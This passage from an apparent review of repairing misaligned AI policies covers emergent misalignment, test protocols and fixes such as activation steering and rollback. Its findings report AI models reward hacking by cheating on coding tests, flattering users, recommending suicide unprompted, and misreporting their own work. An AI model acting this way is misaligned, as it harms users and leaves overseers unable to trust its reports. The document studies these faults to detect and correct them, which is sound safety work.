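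Guo and colleagues also looked for the refusal inside the network. At each layer, they converted the activity into scores for possible next words, then compared the highest score for a word that begins a refusal with the highest for one that begins a compliant answer. After the harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without any training. The harmless training had therefore hidden the correction without removing it, just as the correction had earlier hidden the fault.

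Harmless data can also amplify an existing fault. Wang and colleagues found that an internal version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide without being asked. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human-written data made these recommendations more common.

Other corrections have lasted better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shaped models' behaviour through their pretraining text, and later harmless training to improve their abilities left their misalignment rates about the same. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used a harder test, fine-tuning on harmful data. The score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07 for a model that had first received reinforcement learning for beneficial traits, and by 0.46 for the same model without it. Both methods involve much more training than a short repair, which may be why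 their effects last, but neither paper compared its method with a short repair directly.

The effect of further training also varies by behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned models with the two models they came from. Many had shifted on tests of misaligned behaviour, even though their training tasks weren't necessarily harmful. The size and direction of the shift varied by category, and on copyright the models became safer on average. An overall safety score could therefore stay the same even if the corrected fault came back.

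### Evidence from inside the network

If fine-tuning makes a model misaligned only by removing the effects of its safety training, the model should resemble its version from before that training. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, before instruction training; the aligned model; and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base and insecure-code versions gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful answer about killing people, while the aligned version gave it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning eroded the earlier alignment and didn't teach the model anything new.

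Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' results suggest that reversion is at most part of the explanation. For each question, they compared the harmlessness of answers from misaligned models and their unaligned predecessors. On the two larger question sets, the average correlation was 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. If the misaligned models had simply reverted, the correlation should have been much higher, although noise in the grading would lower it somewhat.

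Internal measurements can detect a fault before it shows in the answers. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. When only 5% of the training data was bad, this feature was already clearly more active, while the model's misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and whose misalignment score was also 0%.

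But finding such a feature doesn't prove that a fault is hidden. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) strengthened individual features in four open models that were still aligned, and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. So models that never had the fault also contain features that can produce it. It is useful to compare how active the feature is during ordinary use before the fault appears, while it is present and after the repair. A policy like the delivery robot's, which had its fault from the start, has no healthy earlier version to compare with.

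### A test protocol

These experiments suggest five groups of tests. The developer should choose the test cases and pass marks before the repair, and keep those cases out of the repair's training data.

1. **Old failures.** Rerun the cases that led to the correction and calculate the repair rate. Repeat each case, because a fault that appears in one run in ten will usually be absent from a single run.
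2. **Old successes.** Rerun cases that the original policy handled well and calculate the regression rate for each kind of task separately.
3. **Contexts that resemble the original fault.** Keep the task and change the subject, then vary the format, system prompt and available tools. If the agent will use tools, test it with tools. Run an unaffected model on the same prompts where one exists, since some prompts cause trouble in any model.
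4. **Open-ended and multiple-choice measures.** Have the agent write full answers or complete whole tasks, and compare versions at similar answer lengths. Exams alone can miss the damage completely, as they did with Epifano's medical models.
5. **A repeat after further training.** Train a copy on the kind of harmless data it is likely to meet later, then run the first four groups again. Give an unaffected model the same training as a control.

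The third group needs many runs. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found, a sample of 100 answers would include no misaligned ones 66% of the time. Even with the right cue, a developer would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

For the fourth group, a measure of preference between fixed answers can reveal changes too small to show up in a sample of written ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes a bad answer $y^b$ and a good answer $y^g$ to the same prompt and calculates

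$$S = \frac{\log P(y^b\mid x)}{|y^b|} - \frac{\log P(y^g\mid x)}{|y^g|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by this number stops the longer answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. If $S$ is higher than it was before the fault appeared, the model still leans further towards the bad answer than it used to. But $S$ doesn't estimate how often the model would write such an answer, so it can't replace the open-ended tests.

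For the delivery robot, the third group would include the wet junction with the lights off, with a heavier parcel and in a different building. The further training in the fifth group should use only jobs on dry floors, because the original reward still favours crossing at the wet junction.

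## Retraining, or correcting the agent without changing its weights

If an amended agent fails these tests, its makers can train a new policy from scratch, keep the weights and correct the agent's actions as it runs, or go back to an earlier version.

### The case for retraining

A policy retrained from random weights has never learned the old habit, so an unusual situation or later training cannot bring it back. Retraining also makes the better route easier to discover. A group of eight runs by the delivery robot usually contains no dry one, whereas an untrained policy that chose between the two routes at random would take both in 99% of such groups.

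Retraining often gives the best result when enough compute is available. It did slightly better than REDIRECT, for example, though REDIRECT used only about 1% of the compute. But the cause of the unwanted behaviour remains after retraining unless someone has found and corrected it. If the delivery robot's makers retrain it with the old reward, the new policy will learn to cross the wet floor too. Retraining a language model also usually repeats only the later stages of training, so the model keeps whatever it learned from its first training text.

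### Recognising bad actions and training again

Correcting a reward is hard when people can recognise a bad action but can't define it. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, use labelled examples instead of a definition:

1. Record runs of the original policy, and have an expert label actions as desirable or undesirable in the states where they occurred.
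2. Fit a *decision tree* to the labels. This is a classifier that asks a series of simple questions about the state and the action.
3. Have engineers read the tree and correct it if necessary.
4. Train a new policy, lowering the reward whenever the tree flags an action.

The last step multiplies a positive reward by a modifier between 0 and 1, and divides a negative reward by the same modifier. Suppose the tree flags the delivery robot's first step onto the wet floor, a step that normally earns −1. A modifier of 0.25 turns this into −4. The short route then earns 1, the same as the long one, so the modifier has to be below 0.25 to stop the crossings. An action that earns zero gets no penalty, however small the modifier.

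Carmel and Katz tested the method on three systems:

| System | Unwanted behaviour | Reduction | Reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet congestion control (Aurora) | Sending data more slowly when the network is clear | About 60% | Same or higher | Up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Giving empty lanes a green light while others are jammed | 89.4% | Higher | About 11% per episode |
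| The game Snake | Turning away from an apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | 1.5% lower | About 1% |

In the first two systems, the unwanted behaviour worked against the agent's goal, so correcting it didn't require giving up reward. The delivery robot's shortcut is harder to remove because the robot gets more reward with it than without it.

The labels also came from simple rules. In the Aurora test, slowing down counted as undesirable if delays were very low and the ratio of packets sent to packets received had stayed below 1.2 for ten steps. The tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. It can evidently recover a rule someone had already written, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can learn a fault that experts can recognise but can't define.

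### Practising where the agent went wrong

When a fault is rare, training has few chances to correct it. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, *ε-retrain*, that makes the agent practise where it broke a rule. Whenever the agent breaks a rule, the method takes the state just before the violation and defines a small box around it, with a narrow range for each input. It merges similar boxes. Each new run starts inside one of the boxes with probability ε, and anywhere in the environment otherwise. ε falls as training continues.

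Marzari and colleagues added this to two Lagrangian methods. With the first method, the share of training steps on which the agent broke its constraint fell from 57% to 4% for a simulated hopping robot and from 33% to zero for a running one. The share hardly changed in a navigation task (46% to 44%), and it rose from 44% to 59% in a power-grid task. The second method showed the same pattern.

By the end of training, all the versions met their cost limits, and the hopping and running robots earned more reward without ε-retrain. The main benefit of ε-retrain was therefore fewer violations during training. The method needs a cost signal and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Violations in a simulator hurt nobody, so reducing them matters less than it would on a real robot.

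These agents learned from scratch and collected their mistakes during training. Someone could begin with a trained policy instead, but starting more runs at the wet junction wouldn't make the delivery robot any more likely to choose the dry route there.

### Adding a small correction to each action

If the developer keeps the original weights frozen, the network can't forget anything, and the developer can remove the correction by switching it off. The agent as a whole may still get worse at other tasks, because the correction changes what it does.

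A *residual controller* is a small network whose output is added to the original policy's action. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, train one by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success:

$$a = \pi_0(s) + \pi_{\text{res}}(s), \qquad -\alpha < \pi_{\text{res}}(s) < \alpha.$$

The bound $\alpha$ limits the correction at each step. The small network starts out random, so at first the robot mostly uses the original action alone. The probability of adding the correction then rises steadily to 100%.

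On eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance, this brought policies trained by imitation to nearly perfect success when they received exact object positions. The robots also kept the smooth movements learned from demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning generally did poorly. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its untrained value network pushed the policy off course, which is the problem Wexler and colleagues found.

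The robot has to run both networks at every step. Training the small one takes many runs in the environment and a success signal that counts an unacceptable route as a failure. Because the correction is bounded, the method is better suited to a gripper that closes slightly off-centre than to a robot that takes the wrong corridor. It also needs continuous actions, because it adds a small amount to each action, which is impossible with a discrete command such as "turn left".

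### Choosing among the policy's own proposals

A policy that sometimes acts well may need only a better way to choose among its possible actions. In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) label the runs from a robot's ordinary evaluation as successes or failures, then train a *verifier* to predict from a state and a proposed action whether the run will succeed. When the robot runs, the policy proposes several actions, typically ten, and the robot takes the one the verifier scores highest. Another version uses the verifier to adjust an action while the policy is still generating it.

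In a simple navigation test, an agent could pass through a wide gap or a narrow one, and its demonstrations used both equally. Small disturbances to its position often made it fail at the narrow gap. Choosing from 30 proposals steered it towards the wide gap and raised its success rate from 59% to 90%.

The UF-OPS method raised success rates by 25 to 80 percentage points on five real tasks with a two-armed robot. Each verifier learned from only 60 runs, and each policy had 20 test attempts per task.

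The runs have to come from the policy that the verifier will guide. When Attarian and colleagues used runs from a different policy on the same task, the success rate usually stayed about the same or fell, in the worst case from 81% to 28%. Regressions therefore still need to be measured even when the weights don't change.

UF-OPS also needs varied proposals. Attarian and colleagues stopped training some of their simulated policies early because fully trained ones can propose nearly the same action every time. The delivery robot has this problem. Ten proposals at the junction would include the dry route only 10% of the time, so even with a perfect verifier, the robot would still cross on 90% of its runs. Including the dry route 95% of the time would take about 300 proposals.

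The choice of score also matters. One of the two verifiers predicts how soon the run will succeed, so it would favour the shortcut unless the labels count a wet crossing as a failure.

### Planning around the fault

A planner can consider actions that the original policy would rarely propose. *Residual-MPPI* uses a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, it works like this:

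1. Predict where the original policy would take the agent over the next few steps.
2. Create many variations by adding random noise to the actions.
3. Score each variation, mainly by $\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl[r_R(s_t,a_t) + \omega'\log\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)\bigr]$.
4. Average the variations, giving higher scores more weight, and take the first action of the result.

Here $r_R$ is the new reward, such as a penalty for leaving the road. As in residual Q-learning, the original policy's log-probabilities replace its unknown reward, so the new reward has to outweigh any preference the original policy has for the unwanted behaviour.

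The main test used GT Sophy 1.0, an agent that had beaten the best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. It often cut across the grass, which would be risky in a real car. These are averages over 30 laps:

| Driver | Lap time (s) | Steps off the course |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 117.8 | 93 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9 |
| Residual-MPPI, dynamics model updated during use | 122.9 | 4 |
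| Residual Q-learning, 80,000 laps of training | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The planner removed most of the fault but added about five seconds to each lap. Its dynamics model needed roughly 2,000 laps of data, plus 100 for the update. Residual Q-learning stayed on the course more reliably but drove much more slowly, and it still couldn't finish a lap after 2,000 laps of training.

Without the original policy's log-probabilities, the planner couldn't complete a lap. A variant that replaced them with a reward for the original task also failed, probably because it planned only a short way ahead. The log-probabilities also reflect later consequences.

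The planner needs an accurate dynamics model, the original policy's action probabilities and enough computing power to plan at every step. It can't account for a problem beyond its planning horizon unless the original policy already avoids it. The racing results come from a game, so they don't show how well the planner would control a real car, which moves less predictably.

### Steering a language model's internal activity

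Developers can change a language model's internal activity as it writes. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model working as a coding agent. They took the difference between its average activity in sentences where it cheated and in sentences where it declined to cheat, which gives a direction $v$ in the space of possible activity.

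One way to steer the model is to subtract a fixed amount of $v$ at every token of its reasoning. The other, *activation capping*, acts only when the activity $h$ extends too far in that direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v\cdot h - \tau)\,v.$$

With $\tau = 2$, for example, the method would reduce a value of 5 to 2 and leave a value of 1 unchanged.

Meek and colleagues tested the model on 30 programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and on the original versions of the same tasks. They ran each task twice. The table shows some of the settings they tried:

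| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honest work | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Subtracting the cheating direction | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Adding a direction found by optimisation | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Steering clearly reduced cheating without an obvious loss of skill. But with 60 runs behind each percentage, the apparent improvement from 75% to 82% could be chance, and these results don't show a clear difference between steering and giving the model written rules.

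Meek and colleagues argue that rules are easier to defeat than steering. When the user told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it passing the tests, most of the rules' benefit disappeared. They didn't test steering with the same instruction, so the comparison is incomplete.

The cheating direction also affects behaviour outside programming. Subtracting more of it reduced cheating on written tasks from 42% to 28%. Another direction, optimised for refusing to cheat, reduced cheating to 6%, but unusable answers rose from 4% to 11%. Pushing the model towards the cheating direction made the characters in its short stories lie more often.

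Steering requires access to the model's internal activity at every token, which customers who use a model over the internet usually don't have. It also requires labelled examples of the fault. If a model cheats because it can't solve a task, steering may get it to submit honest work that fails, but it doesn't teach the model to solve the task.

### Withdrawing an update

When an update causes the fault, the developer can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

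OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a sycophantic update. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

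The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

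OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose a rollback over a quick round of fine-tuning, but its account suggests a reason. It was still working out the cause, and without a test for the fault it would have struggled to tell whether a repair had worked. Restoring the old model gave it time to find the cause and develop a test. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

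In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model had become less lazy but worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

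Withdrawal also loses the update's improvements, and it works only if an earlier version is acceptable, which rules it out for the delivery robot.

### Comparing the options

All the run-time corrections leave the fault in the original weights, so the unwanted behaviour can return if a correction fails or if somebody copies the policy without it. Developers can combine options, for example by using a run-time correction while they prepare an amendment.

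| Option | Compute | Data needed | Original reward needed? | Risk to other skills | Reversible? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Usually much less than retraining | Examples or feedback on the fault, plus behaviour to preserve | Depends on the method | Forgetting | Yes, with a copy of the old weights | A settled fault with a known alternative |
| Retraining | Highest | Corrected data, or an environment to train in | Yes, in corrected form, unless the policy learns by imitation | Any behaviour may change | Yes, with a copy of the old policy | A flawed reward or dataset whose fault is known |
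| Residual controller | Many training runs; a second small network in use | A success signal and an environment | No | Limited by the size of the correction | Yes | Small errors in continuous movements |
| Verifier | Little training; several proposals per step | Labelled runs of the same policy | No | High if the verifier is unreliable | Yes | A policy that already acts well some of the time |
| Run-time planning | High at every step | A dynamics model, action probabilities and a new reward | No | Depends on the dynamics model | Yes | A new requirement for a skilled policy |
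| Activation steering | Very little | Labelled examples and access to internal activity | No | Side effects on related behaviour | Yes | A language model's tendency with a clear internal signal |
| Withdrawal | Almost none | An acceptable earlier version | No | Loses the update's improvements | Yes | A fault that a recent update introduced |
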